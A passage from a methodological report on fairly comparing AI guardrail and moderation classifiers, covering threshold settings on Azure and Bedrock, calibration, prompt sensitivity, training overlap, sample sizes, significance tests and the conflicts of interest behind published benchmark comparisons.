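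Azure's service leaves the choice of cut-off to the customer. According to Microsoft's *QuickStart*, a direct call returns a severity of 0, 2, 4 or 6 for each category, or a severity from 0 to 7 on request. The shorter scale merges neighbouring levels, so text with a severity of 3 is returned as 2. Neither scale includes a verdict, so a published result for "Azure" is hard to interpret unless the cut-off is reported. Microsoft does set a default cut-off for the filters around OpenAI models on Azure, the medium level mentioned earlier.

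That default affects which messages in a test set the filter catches. In one of Microsoft's examples of low-severity text, someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide asks for advice. The default filter lets such a message through. A mental-health app's developers may want to catch it, and could do so by changing one setting.

The setting names are easy to confuse because a "low" threshold on Azure flags the most content, while a "low" filter strength on Bedrock blocks the least. Microsoft describes the low threshold in its own table as the "least restrictive setting", although it flags everything the other thresholds flag and more.

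On Bedrock, the customer can set different filter strengths for prompts and replies, and can have the filter detect content without blocking it, according to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*. An evaluator can therefore test all three strengths with one run, by running every item at high strength in detection mode and recording the confidence levels. Counting only medium and high confidence gives the result for medium strength, and counting only high confidence gives the result for low strength. The AWS console's defaults are medium for the five harm categories and high for prompt attacks, according to *Control*, a page from the cloud-management software company Turbot.

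Software between the evaluator and the service can have its own defaults. LangWatch's *Azure Content Safety* documents a tool that calls Azure's service and flags anything at severity 1 or above unless the user changes the threshold. Two evaluators could therefore both report "Azure with default settings" but have used very different cut-offs.

For an open-weight guard model, the evaluator has to choose between the two scoring methods described earlier. The first uses the probability of "unsafe", and the second divides that by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe". Liu and colleagues used the second in their calibration study. Suppose a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.45 and "safe" 0.30, with the remaining 0.25 spread over other words. The first method gives a score of 0.45 and the second gives 0.60, so at a threshold of 0.5 only the second flags the item. The evaluator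 should use the same method for all the models and always take each model's most probable word, since random sampling could change the verdict between runs.

### Defaults, tuned thresholds or equal false alarms

An evaluator can leave every classifier on its default settings, tune every threshold on the same separate data, or set every threshold to give the same false-alarm rate. All three rules are even-handed, but they can produce different winners. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful and 100 safe items and the deployer considers both kinds of error equally bad. The figures are invented, and each cell gives misses plus false alarms:

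| Rule | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 20 + 10 = **30** | 40 + 4 = 44 | 7 + 40 = 47 |
| Tuned for the fewest errors | 20 + 10 = 30 | 10 + 15 = **25** | 22 + 5 = 27 |
| False-alarm rate of 2% | 38 + 2 = 40 | 50 + 2 = 52 | 26 + 2 = **28** |

A performs best at default settings because its maker's threshold happens to suit this deployer. B makes the fewest errors after tuning. C is best for a deployer who can tolerate at most two false alarms per hundred safe messages.

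Testing classifiers at their default settings is right for customers who will never change them, which probably describes many customers. But the result reflects both the quality of the classifier and its maker's guess about what customers want. Testing defaults also requires a default, and Azure's direct service doesn't have one.

Tuning suits a deployer that has labelled data and will tune its chosen classifier anyway. Every classifier must be tuned on the same items and for the same goal, such as the lowest loss under the deployer's cost ratio. The test must exclude those items, because a threshold chosen on test items looks better in the test than it will on new items.

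The averages in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* break this last rule. For each benchmark, the Qwen Team used whichever of the strict and loose modes scored higher. Switching modes can be reasonable, since benchmarks differ in how strict their policies are, and Qwen presents the ability to adapt as the purpose of the third label. But the evaluator should choose the mode by reading each benchmark's policy before seeing any scores, because a deployer can't pick a mode after learning which one worked better.

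Setting thresholds so that every classifier has the same false-alarm rate works well when the deployer has a fixed limit on how many legitimate users it will inconvenience or how many flags its reviewers can read. The evaluator chooses each threshold using safe items that are not in the test set, so the false-alarm rates on the test set will match only roughly, and the report should give the measured rates.

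Many classifiers can't be set to a chosen false-alarm rate. Bedrock has three active strengths per category, and a classifier that returns only a label has a single false-alarm rate. The evaluator can instead adjust the other classifiers to match the fixed one. For example, if the fixed classifier flags 7% of safe items, the evaluator adjusts the others to flag 7% too and then compares recall.

If there is room to report results under two rules for choosing settings, the most useful pair is the defaults and one of the others. A classifier that does badly on its default settings but well after tuning is still a good product for a customer willing to spend a day tuning it.

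### What the area under the ROC curve adds

The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the AUC introduced earlier is the area under this curve. Because the AUC covers all thresholds, a badly chosen default doesn't affect it, so it is a good way to find classifiers that would improve with tuning.

AUC can't replace the error rates, though. If we join the known points of the three invented classifiers with straight lines, the area under the curve is about 0.87 for A and 0.91 for both B and C. But at a false-alarm rate of 2%, C catches 74 of the 100 harmful items and B catches only 50. Most of the area comes from false-alarm rates that no deployer would accept, so the evaluator should also report recall at one or two rates that matter in practice.

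A classifier that returns only labels gives a single point on the curve, and many curves pass through one point. If its recall is r and its false-alarm rate is f, the area could be anything between

r(1 − f) and 1 − f(1 − r)

If a classifier returns only labels, with a recall r of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate f of 0.10, the AUC of its underlying score could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98. Some software reports an "AUC" for such a classifier by drawing straight lines from its single point to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the ROC plot. The result is (r + 1 − f) / 2, or 0.85 here, which is the balanced accuracy. Comparing it with a real AUC puts the label-only classifier at a disadvantage.

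Some of the newest models, including OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, don't reveal the probabilities of their answers, so Hu left gpt-5.4-mini's entries blank for the measures that need them. Other services return levels instead. Azure's four severity levels give three usable thresholds, enough for a rough curve. But because the levels measure severity rather than confidence, a mild insult that Azure identifies correctly still lowers the area under the curve.

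### One label that moved a model from tenth place to first

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label shows how far a single setting can move a classifier. Harsh and colleagues counted it as unsafe in their ranking of 14 models, and also published the results of counting it as safe. The false-alarm rates and the last two rows below follow from their published figures:

| | Controversial counts as safe | Controversial counts as unsafe |
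|---|---|---|
| Recall | 46.8% | 84.0% |
| Precision | 89.1% | 68.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.9% | 46.0% |
| F1 | 61.3% | 75.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Rank by recall | 10th | 1st |
| Rank by F1 | 8th | 2nd |

On this benchmark, the stricter setting catches about 16,000 more harmful items and raises about 14,000 more false alarms. Balanced accuracy hardly changes, so the stricter setting mostly replaces missed harmful items with false alarms. If 5% of items were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, it would raise about 20 more false alarms for each additional harmful item it caught.

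Harsh and colleagues justify their choice by arguing that a production system has to either block or allow a message, and that content in this group is harmful in context and should be flagged. Their position is consistent, but they didn't adjust the other models for higher recall in the same way. The ranking therefore compares Qwen3Guard at its most sensitive setting with models that might also have caught more harmful content at a lower threshold.

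Qwen3Guard's less sensitive setting is better than its tenth-place rank suggests, with higher recall and fewer false alarms than ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard on the benchmark as a whole. A deployer could also block only the items labelled unsafe and send those labelled controversial to reviewers. Evaluators should report the two settings as separate rows and state which one they would have chosen without seeing the results.

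### Does a confidence of 90% mean right nine times out of ten?

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on 90% of the items where its confidence is 90%. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts items into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of items in each bin. Suppose 80 of 100 items fall in a bin with an average confidence of 98% and an accuracy of 85%, and the other 20 fall in a bin with an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 55%. The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 5 = 11.4 percentage points.

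Calibration matters because it connects thresholds to costs. If p is the true probability that an item is harmful and one miss is as bad as λ false alarms, flagging is worthwhile when pλ > 1 − p, which means

p > 1 / (1 + λ)

If missing a harmful item is 10 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the best threshold for a calibrated score is 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09. This formula doesn't work for an uncalibrated score, so the deployer has to find the threshold by trial on labelled data.

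Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets and found them poorly calibrated. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, 14.4 points, and MD-Judge the lowest on replies, 11.4 points. Several models, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, made most of their predictions on one test set with more than 90% confidence. Calibration error varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4 points on a set of plainly harmful requests and 33.8 on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

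Guardrails seem to do worse on unfamiliar formats. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, tested guardrails on records of AI agents at work and on custom policies. Every public guardrail they tested had an error above 30 points on at least one of these formats.

Temperature scaling is the standard remedy for miscalibrated scores. It divides the raw values behind the score by a number T, which the evaluator fits on labelled data. If the raw value for "unsafe" is 4 higher than the one for "safe", the score is 0.98. With T = 4, the difference falls to 1 and the score to 0.73. Scaling doesn't change the order of the scores or any verdict at a threshold of 0.5.

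Hu applied temperature scaling to six general-purpose models acting as moderators. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, which means all six were overconfident, and scaling cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. For Gemma-2-9B, the error fell from 16.9 to 3.7 points.

Liu and colleagues got much smaller gains with the same method. They fitted the temperature on XSTest and used it on all the other datasets. WildGuard's average error on prompts fell from 14.4 to 14.0 points and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1, while MD-Judge's average error on replies rose from 11.4 to 14.5. Hu had fitted each temperature on half of a pool of items and tested it on the other half, so both halves came from the same seven datasets. The models also differ, but the most likely lesson is that a temperature works on data similar to the data used to fit it.

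Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. It measures a model's bias toward "safe" or "unsafe" on an empty message and corrects for it. Given a single space, WildGuard assigned "safe" a probability of 99.5%, while the stricter of two Aegis models assigned it only 29.4%.

Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can change verdicts. If that Aegis model gives a message a 60% chance of being unsafe, dividing each probability by its value for the empty message lowers that chance to 38%. Correcting one classifier this way also moves its threshold, so evaluators should treat the correction as tuning.

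Even a perfectly calibrated score depends on prevalence. If 5% of messages in traffic are harmful, the odds of harm at a given score are 1/19 of those on a balanced test set. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 on the test set but 9 to 19 on the traffic, which is a probability of 32%. A deployer should correct for this before using the cost formula.

Good calibration doesn't imply good detection. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error in Hu's main ranking but missed 54% of harmful items. A classifier used to send doubtful items to reviewers needs to be less confident when it is wrong. When Hu removed the least confident half of the items, the error rate on the rest fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo. Temperature scaling can't improve these figures because it keeps the order of the scores.

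### Prompts for classifiers that take a policy

Some classifiers take a written policy in their prompt, so the prompt's wording is another setting. If one classifier gets a careful page of rules and another gets a single line, the comparison partly measures how well the evaluator wrote each policy. An obvious solution is to give all of these classifiers the same policy text.

The policy text should go where each model's documentation says to put it. For gpt-oss-safeguard, that is the system prompt. inclusionAI's *SingGuard 8b* describes a function that inserts the policy into the model's own chat template and has an option for fast thinking. A home-made template may use a format the model was not trained on, so poor results could be the evaluator's fault.

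Using the same wording for every classifier can be unfair, because Shieldstral takes a short question while OpenAI recommends several hundred tokens with examples. If time allows, an evaluator can run each classifier twice, once with the shared text and once with the same rules arranged as its maker advises. If a classifier does much better on the second run, deployers know it needs careful prompting. Evaluators who refine prompts by trial and error should use the tuning data and make the same number of attempts for each classifier.

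Small prompt changes can have large effects even when they leave the policy intact. Hu tested four general-purpose models on three datasets, asking them to answer "(A)" to flag an item and "(B)" to leave it alone, then repeated the test with the letters swapped. The swap reversed the main type of error, from false alarms to misses or the other way round, in four of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewording the instructions reversed it in only one.

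| Model and dataset | Original: false alarms / misses | Letters swapped | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | 3% / 80% | 73% / 2% | 6% / 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26% / 6% | 4% / 46% | 30% / 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97% / 0% | 33% / 3% | 49% / 1% |

The four reversals all came from OLMo and Gemma. Counting only reversals understates the problem, because Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell by 64 points without its main type of error changing. Part of Llama's 85% false-alarm rate in Hu's main results probably comes from a bias toward the letter A.

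Hu kept the prompt and the order of the letters fixed for all models, which makes the conditions equal but doesn't remove the bias. Running both orders and averaging the scores would be better. Dedicated guard models avoid this problem when they answer in their own format, though Hu didn't test how sensitive they are to rewording. For any classifier that takes a written prompt, the evaluator should publish the exact text and try at least two or three paraphrases. If the ranking changes between paraphrases, the difference between the classifiers is too small to rely on.

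### Training overlap

A classifier has an advantage on items that it saw in training, and usually a smaller one on new items from the same source. The evaluator should check each maker's documentation and publish a table with one entry for every classifier and test source. Four entries are enough:

- trained on the test items themselves
- trained on other items from the same source
- no overlap according to the documentation
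- unknown

For hosted services, the overlap between training data and test set will often be "unknown". OpenAI says it trained its moderation model on production data, public data and synthetic examples, but it doesn't list the public datasets. Treating "unknown" as "no overlap" would favor developers that disclose less about their training data.

Results on test sets that overlap with a classifier's training data should go in a separate row, as in Hu's comparison of guard models. Suppose classifier A scores 90% on two test sets from sources it trained on and 70% on two others, while classifier B trained on none of these sources and scores 78% on all four. A has the higher average, 80% to 78%, but scores 8 points lower than B on the two sets that are new to both. Scores on those two sets are the better guide for a deployer, whose messages will also be new to both classifiers.

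The table should list individual test sets, as Pham and colleagues' model illustrates. They built its training data from WildGuard, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, and four of their six standard prompt-and-reply benchmarks have the same names, so results on those four are weak evidence of how the model handles new material. Their main finding is stronger evidence because it concerns three other benchmarks, on which the model's F1 was an average of 45 points higher than that of the version it started from.

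Removing every overlapping test set would leave few public ones, and those might differ for each pair of classifiers. New items are a better solution, because a model dated September 2024 can't have trained on messages that people wrote in 2026.

### Failed calls, unreadable answers and model versions

Some calls will fail, and some models will write something other than a valid label. The evaluator needs a rule for these cases before the test begins, because leaving them out can flatter a classifier. Suppose that 10 of 100 harmful items produce no verdict and the classifier flags 72 of the other 90:

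| Treatment of the 10 failures | Recall |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.80 |
| Count them as allowed | 0.72 |
| Count them as flagged | 0.82 |

How to score a failed classifier call depends on what the deployer's software does next. A failure on a harmful item is a miss if the software lets the message through, and a failure on a safe item is a false alarm if it blocks the message. A fair procedure is to retry each failed call a fixed number of times, apply the deployer's rule to calls that still fail, and publish separate failure rates for harmful and safe items. Harsh and colleagues left error outputs out of their scores. In Hu's main test, the choice would hardly have mattered because only 2 of 8,388 outputs were unreadable, but long or strange inputs can cause many more failures.

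When Azure's filter blocks a prompt to a hosted OpenAI model, the request can return an HTTP 400 error with a code that identifies the content filter. A script that discards all errors would therefore drop the items that the filter caught. Errors can also be mistaken for safe results. When a developer asks OpenAI's service for moderation together with a generated reply, the moderation field may contain an error message instead of scores, and careless code could read the missing flag as "safe".

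Evaluators should also record a model version and a date for each result. According to OpenAI's *Moderations*, customers can request either the latest model or a dated one, "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", and a test should use the dated name. Azure's requests also include a date, but it identifies the version of the interface, and the model behind it may change separately. For Bedrock, evaluators should record the region and filter tier as well as the filter strengths.

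For open-weight models, the record should include the exact release, the numerical precision and the software that ran the model. For services without a fixed version, the evaluator can send the same hundred items on the first and last day of testing. If the verdicts differ more between those two days than between repeated calls on one day, the model has probably changed and the evaluator should rerun the comparison.

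### Latency and price

Speed and price are easy to measure, but comparing them is unfair unless they are measured with the same settings that produced the accuracy figures. If a report takes a model's accuracy from its slow reasoning mode and its speed from its fast mode, it describes a combination that neither mode offers.

To compare response times, the evaluator should send every classifier the same messages, in the same order, with the same number of concurrent requests. A guard model takes longer to process a long conversation than a short question. For hosted services, the measured time includes the network, so the evaluator should send every request from the region where the deployer's servers are. For open-weight models, the report should name the hardware and exclude model loading time.

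Average latency alone can mislead. If 95 of 100 calls take 0.1 seconds and five take 3 seconds, the average is about 0.25 seconds, which matches neither group. The median and the 95th and 99th percentiles are more informative because users notice the slow calls. The delay users experience also depends on where the classifier runs in the pipeline. OpenAI's moderation scores for a streamed reply arrive only after the reply is complete, so a deployer who waits for them loses the benefit of streaming.

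Price is best given per million messages of a stated length. OpenAI's moderation service is free within its rate limits. A self-hosted model has no fee per message, but the hardware costs money. A server that costs $2 an hour and handles 50 messages a second can process 180,000 messages an hour, at about $11 per million. If real traffic keeps it busy only a tenth of the time, the price rises to about $111 per million. A deployer with little traffic may therefore find a paid service cheaper than a self-hosted model.

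Policies increase the cost of running a classifier. With a 500-token policy and a 100-token message, the classifier processes six times as much text as the message alone, unless the software can store its work on the policy and reuse it. A classifier that checks one harm category at a time needs eight calls to cover eight categories. If an evaluator used eight calls in the accuracy test, the reported price should include all eight, and so should the latency if the calls run one after another.

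## How many test items a category needs

A classifier that catches 20 of 25 harmful items and one that catches 160 of 200 both have a measured recall of 80%, but the second measurement is much more reliable. With another 25 items from the same source, the first classifier could easily have caught 17 or 22. Single harm categories often have this few test items, so an evaluator needs to know how large a difference in recall chance alone could produce.

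### The range around a measured recall

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests, each with fresh items from the same source. For a rate p measured on n items, Wilson's method gives

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 20 catches out of 25, the centre is 0.760 and the half-width 0.151, so the interval runs from 61% to 91%. The table shows how it narrows as the set grows:

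| Harmful items | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 61% to 91% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |
| 800 | 640 | 77% to 83% |

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many items. The test-set grid described earlier has 800 harmful items, 100 in each category, so a classifier's overall recall would have an interval about 6 points wide, but its recall in any one category would have an interval about 16 points wide.

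Many evaluations use a simpler interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which relies on the central limit theorem and works well for thousands of items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it is too narrow for small sets and has zero width when a model gets every item right. They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated tests with true success rates between 2% and 98%. With 15 items, the simple interval contained the true rate 69% of the time and Wilson's 96%. With 100 items, the figures were 91% and 95%. The simple interval is least reliable for rates near 0% and 100%, and a good classifier's false-alarm rate is near 0%.

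F1 needs a different method because it isn't a simple share of items. Bowyer and colleagues simulate many plausible versions of the four outcome counts and calculate F1 for each. For the first worked example in this report, with 80 true positives, 10 false positives and 20 misses, their method gives an interval of about 0.77 to 0.89 around the F1 of 0.84. A difference of one or two points on a 200-item test could therefore easily be due to chance.

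Advice on error bars for language-model tests is fairly recent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) set out the basic methods, including paired comparisons and corrections for related questions. NIST, the US standards institute, sought comments until March 2026 on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Arawjo, the draft calls for confidence intervals, but such guidelines often leave readers to choose the method. A separate NIST report uses statistical models that also estimate each item's difficulty, and tries them on 22 language models. All these methods measure the uncertainty that comes from which items happened to be in the test, but they don't correct for wrong labels.

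### When a classifier misses nothing

A perfect result on a small category is weak evidence of a low miss rate. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n items is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. This gives the "rule of three", which says that with no misses in n items, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

If a classifier catches all 25 test items in a category, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is about 12%. With 100 items, the limit is about 3%. Developers of a mental-health app who want evidence of a miss rate below 1% for messages about planned suicide need about 300 such messages, and the classifier has to catch them all. If it misses one, they need about 475.

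The rule also applies to false alarms, where the consequences can be larger. A classifier with no false alarms on 100 safe items could still have a false-alarm rate of 3%. At that rate, if 1% of real messages are harmful and the classifier catches 80% of them, its precision would be about 21%, although it was 100% on the test set.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests guardrails for AI agents that operate a computer. The guardrail receives the user's instruction, the screen and the agent's next action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview correctly labeled all 49 actions taken from ordinary runs, and its published F1 on them is 1.00 ± 0.00. By the rule of three, its true error rate on such actions could still be about 6%. The published interval has no width because it was computed with the bootstrap, which resamples the test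 results, and those results contain no errors.

### Comparing classifiers item by item

Suppose classifier A catches 88 of 100 harmful items in a category and classifier B catches 80 of the same 100. Their Wilson intervals, 80% to 93% and 71% to 87%, overlap. The overlap doesn't settle whether A is better, because the intervals don't account for both classifiers being tested on the same items. Only the items that one classifier caught and the other missed are evidence of which is better.

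McNemar's exact test compares two classifiers using only the items that one got right and the other got wrong. Suppose that, out of 100 items, A alone was right on 12 and B alone on four. If the classifiers were equally good, each of these 16 items would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more heads in 16 tosses is 2,517 / 65,536, or 3.8%. Doubling it to include the chance of B being ahead by as much gives a p-value of 0.08, so the eight-point gap isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

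The same eight-point gap can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how often the classifiers disagree:

| Only A right | Only B right | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.22 |

Readers need more than the two recalls to choose between these rows. Publishing each classifier's verdict on each item gives them the missing information and lets them run the test separately for harmful and safe items.

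The exact test is conservative when the numbers are small. A variant called mid-p counts only half the probability of the observed result, and for 12 against four it gives 0.049. Arawjo recommends mid-p for tests of 15 to 100 items. An evaluator should choose between the two versions before seeing the results, because their p-values here fall on opposite sides of 5%, and could sensibly treat either result as borderline.

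The paired bootstrap gives a range for the gap in accuracy instead of a p-value. From the 324 actions in their test, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan drew 324 at random, allowing repeats and keeping the two guardrails' verdicts on each action together. They calculated the difference in accuracy and repeated the process 10,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of those differences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was 3.1 points more accurate than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an interval of ± 6.2 points, or roughly −3 to +9. Both no difference and a nine-point lead would fit the data, so the test shows neither that GPT-5.1 is better nor that the two are equally good.

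Pairing narrowed this interval to ± 6.2 points. The two models' accuracies had intervals of ± 5.2 and ± 5.4 points, and treating them as independent would have given about ± 7.5 for the difference. Reaching ± 6.2 without pairing would have taken about 45% more items.

Results on smaller subsets are much less certain. Gemini led GPT-5.1 by 16.6 ± 5.9 points overall, but on the 58 actions from tasks with added hazards, GPT-5.1 answered 33 correctly and Gemini 29. Each model's accuracy on that subset has an uncertainty interval of about ± 13 points, so the apparent reversal is probably not worth acting on.

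The bootstrap is also unreliable at that size. In Arawjo's simulations with paired right-or-wrong results, none of the bootstrap intervals reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one item to each kind of disagreement and two to the total before calculating the gap. If only the first classifier is right on 12 of 100 items and only the second is right on four, the interval runs from about −0.2 to +15.9 points.

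### Items needed to detect a ten-point drop

An evaluator can do this arithmetic before collecting any items. Suppose the aim is to detect a drop in recall from 90% to 80%, either between two rivals or between two versions of one classifier. The usual assumptions are a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. If each classifier is tested on different items, the number of harmful items each one needs is about

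n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² and comes from the significance level and the power. With p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.80, n is 196, or 392 items for the two classifiers together.

If both see the same items, the number depends on d, the share of items that exactly one of them catches. With a gap of δ,

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

| Only the better one catches | Only the worse one catches | Shared items needed |
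|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1% | 86 |
| 13% | 3% | 118 |
| 15% | 5% | 149 |
| 18% | 8% | 196 |

The last row assumes that the two classifiers' errors are unrelated. In practice, classifiers tend to misclassify the same items, so one of the earlier rows is more likely to apply. McNemar's exact test needs about 10 to 15 more items than the first two rows show. A hundred harmful items per category is therefore slightly too few to detect a ten-point drop unless the classifiers make mostly the same mistakes.

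Smaller differences take many more items to detect. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% without pairing takes about 680 harmful items per classifier, and detecting a rise in the false-alarm rate from 2% to 5% takes about 590 safe ones. We estimate from the width of OSGuard's interval that one of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right and the other wrong on about a third of the actions. If their true gap is three points, detecting it with 80% power would take more than 2,600 actions, eight times as many as the benchmark has.

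The 80% figure is a convention, and a deployer can change it. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that calculates either the number of items needed to detect a chosen gap or the power of an existing test. Calculating power helps when reading other people's comparisons, because a test with 30% power to detect a ten-point drop would usually miss a real one.

### Eighty comparisons at once

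Five classifiers form ten pairs, so comparing every pair in eight categories takes 80 tests. If all five were equally good in every category, about four of the tests would still be significant at the 5% level, and a report could mistake these chance results for real differences.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. The evaluator sorts the 80 p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/80 = 0.000625, the next with 0.05/79, and so on. Once a p-value exceeds its threshold, it and all the larger ones count as not significant.

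This standard is hard to meet in small categories. If B alone is right on four items, A alone must be right on at least 22 for the p-value to fall below 0.000625. On 100 items, that is an 18-point gap. Designing a test for that threshold takes about 2.3 times as many items, so the 118 in the second row above would become about 270.

Holm's correction is stricter than necessary because the tests share items and classifiers, so their results tend to be correlated. Arawjo found that the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for this correlation, performed well, but recommends it only for 30 or more items. A simpler remedy is to run fewer tests. A deployer that already uses one provider could compare it with the four others in its two most important categories, which makes eight tests, and treat all other comparisons as exploratory. It must choose those eight before seeing the results, because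 picking the eight most striking gaps out of 80 and correcting only for eight would understate the risk of false positives. The *evalci* library applies its correction to every pair of models for this reason.

### Paraphrases count for less than new items

All these formulas assume independent items. Paraphrases of one request break that assumption, because a classifier that misses one version will probably miss the others. If each template produces m items and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template, the effective number of items is

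n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 100 harmful items come from 20 templates with five paraphrases each, and the correlation between results on paraphrases of the same template (ρ) is 0.5, the effective sample size is 100 divided by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The 100 items therefore carry about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval for a recall of 80% widens from 71%–87% to 64%–90%.

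The correlation can be higher than that. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a ρ of about 0.74 for school maths problems from the same template, which differ only in details such as names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 100 problems from ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Going from five to ten variants per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. For programming tasks from the same code repository, ρ was only about 0.04, so items with a common source aren't always near-copies.

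HateCheck's 3,495 template-based sentences come from 460 templates, or about 7.6 sentences per template. If the correlation between sentences from the same template (ρ) were 0.74, they would provide about as much information as 590 independent sentences. That value of ρ comes from maths problems and may not apply to moderation, but it shows how large the effect could be.

McNemar's test has the same problem with paraphrased items. If the 12 items that only A caught are paraphrases of three requests, they are closer to three pieces of evidence than to 12. The standard remedy is to resample whole groups in the bootstrap, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrased questions. This requires many groups. In Qiu's tests, the resulting intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates but only 85% with ten. With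 a fixed budget, writing new requests is almost always better than rewording old ones.

### Why a ranking can be stable at 100 items per dataset

Hu found that Safety-Flag's main ranking could be reproduced with few items. Hu drew random subsets of the benchmark and ranked the same five models by F1 on each. With 100 items from each of the seven datasets, all 200 subsets gave the same order as the full set. With 50 items from each, 92% of the subsets did.

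This is good evidence that a few hundred items can separate very different models. The five F1 scores were 0.82, 0.79, 0.73, 0.64 and 0.44, so only the top two were close, and even they were three points apart. The draws also make the ranking look somewhat more stable than it is, because each contained about 700 items, half of the full set that Hu compared it with. A score from such a draw typically differs from the full-set score by only about 70% as much as a score from a fresh sample of 700 would differ from the true score.

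The result also applies to the pooled score. A draw of 100 items from one dataset has only about 50 harmful ones, too few to measure recall within ten points. Even a full dataset can be too small to rank two models reliably. On ToxiChat, with about 100 harmful items, Mistral-7B missed 7% and Gemma-2-9B missed 13%, the reverse of their order over the whole benchmark. If Gemma caught none of the items that Mistral missed, then Mistral alone caught six items and the p-value for the difference is 0.03. If Gemma caught just one of them, then Mistral alone caught seven and the p-value is 0.07.

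Models with similar accuracy are even harder to tell apart. Outside the main ranking, gpt-5.4-mini was right on 85.6% of all items and gpt-4.1-mini on 84.7%, a gap of about a dozen items in 1,400. gpt-5.4-mini caught about 38 more harmful items but raised about 28 more false alarms, so the two models disagreed on at least 66 items. With 66 disagreements, the p-value for the difference in accuracy is above 0.1, and more disagreements would raise it. The test is therefore too small to establish which model is more accurate overall. It is large enough to show that gpt-4.1-mini misses more harmful items and that gpt-5.4-mini raises more false alarms, because the p-value is at most about 0.03 for the difference in miss rates and 0.01 for the difference in false-alarm rates, however their errors overlap.

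## Published comparisons checked against these requirements

Many buyers choose a guardrail classifier from comparisons that someone else has published. This section puts the same questions to four of them:

- Kumar, in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers* (2026), tested hosted services for the software company TrueFoundry, with 400 items for each of three tasks.
- Artificial Analysis ran 15 models, some in several modes, on three public datasets in partnership with NVIDIA.
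- GuardBench, which Bassani and Sanchez presented in 2024, gathers 40 datasets and has a public leaderboard of 15 models.
- *CircleGuardBench*, from the guardrail company White Circle, covers 17 harm categories and combines accuracy and speed in one score.

### Who ran the test and what they sell

TrueFoundry sells a gateway that connects customers to several guardrail providers through one interface. It has no obvious reason to prefer OpenAI to Microsoft, but it benefits if readers decide that they need more than one provider. Kumar does conclude that no single provider performs best on every task. The results can't show this, because the comparison tested more than one provider only on content moderation. It tested only Azure on personal data and only Pangea, a security service, on prompt injection.

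Four of the 15 models in the Artificial Analysis comparison are NVIDIA's. Artificial Analysis states that it worked independently, but doesn't explain what NVIDIA contributed. A partner can influence a comparison without changing the results, for example by suggesting datasets on which its models do well. It is mildly reassuring that ToxicChat, which makes up a third of the headline score, isn't among the benchmarks NVIDIA reports for its newest guard model, Nemotron 3.5.

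The commercial ties have since grown. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an alliance for benchmarking cyber defence. Its four launch partners include NVIDIA and IBM, whose Granite Guardian was also in the guardrail comparison. Readers should know about these ties, though they don't show that any score is wrong. The Safety Index announced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) is a separate project that measures how well language models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so it doesn't help in choosing a guardrail classifier.

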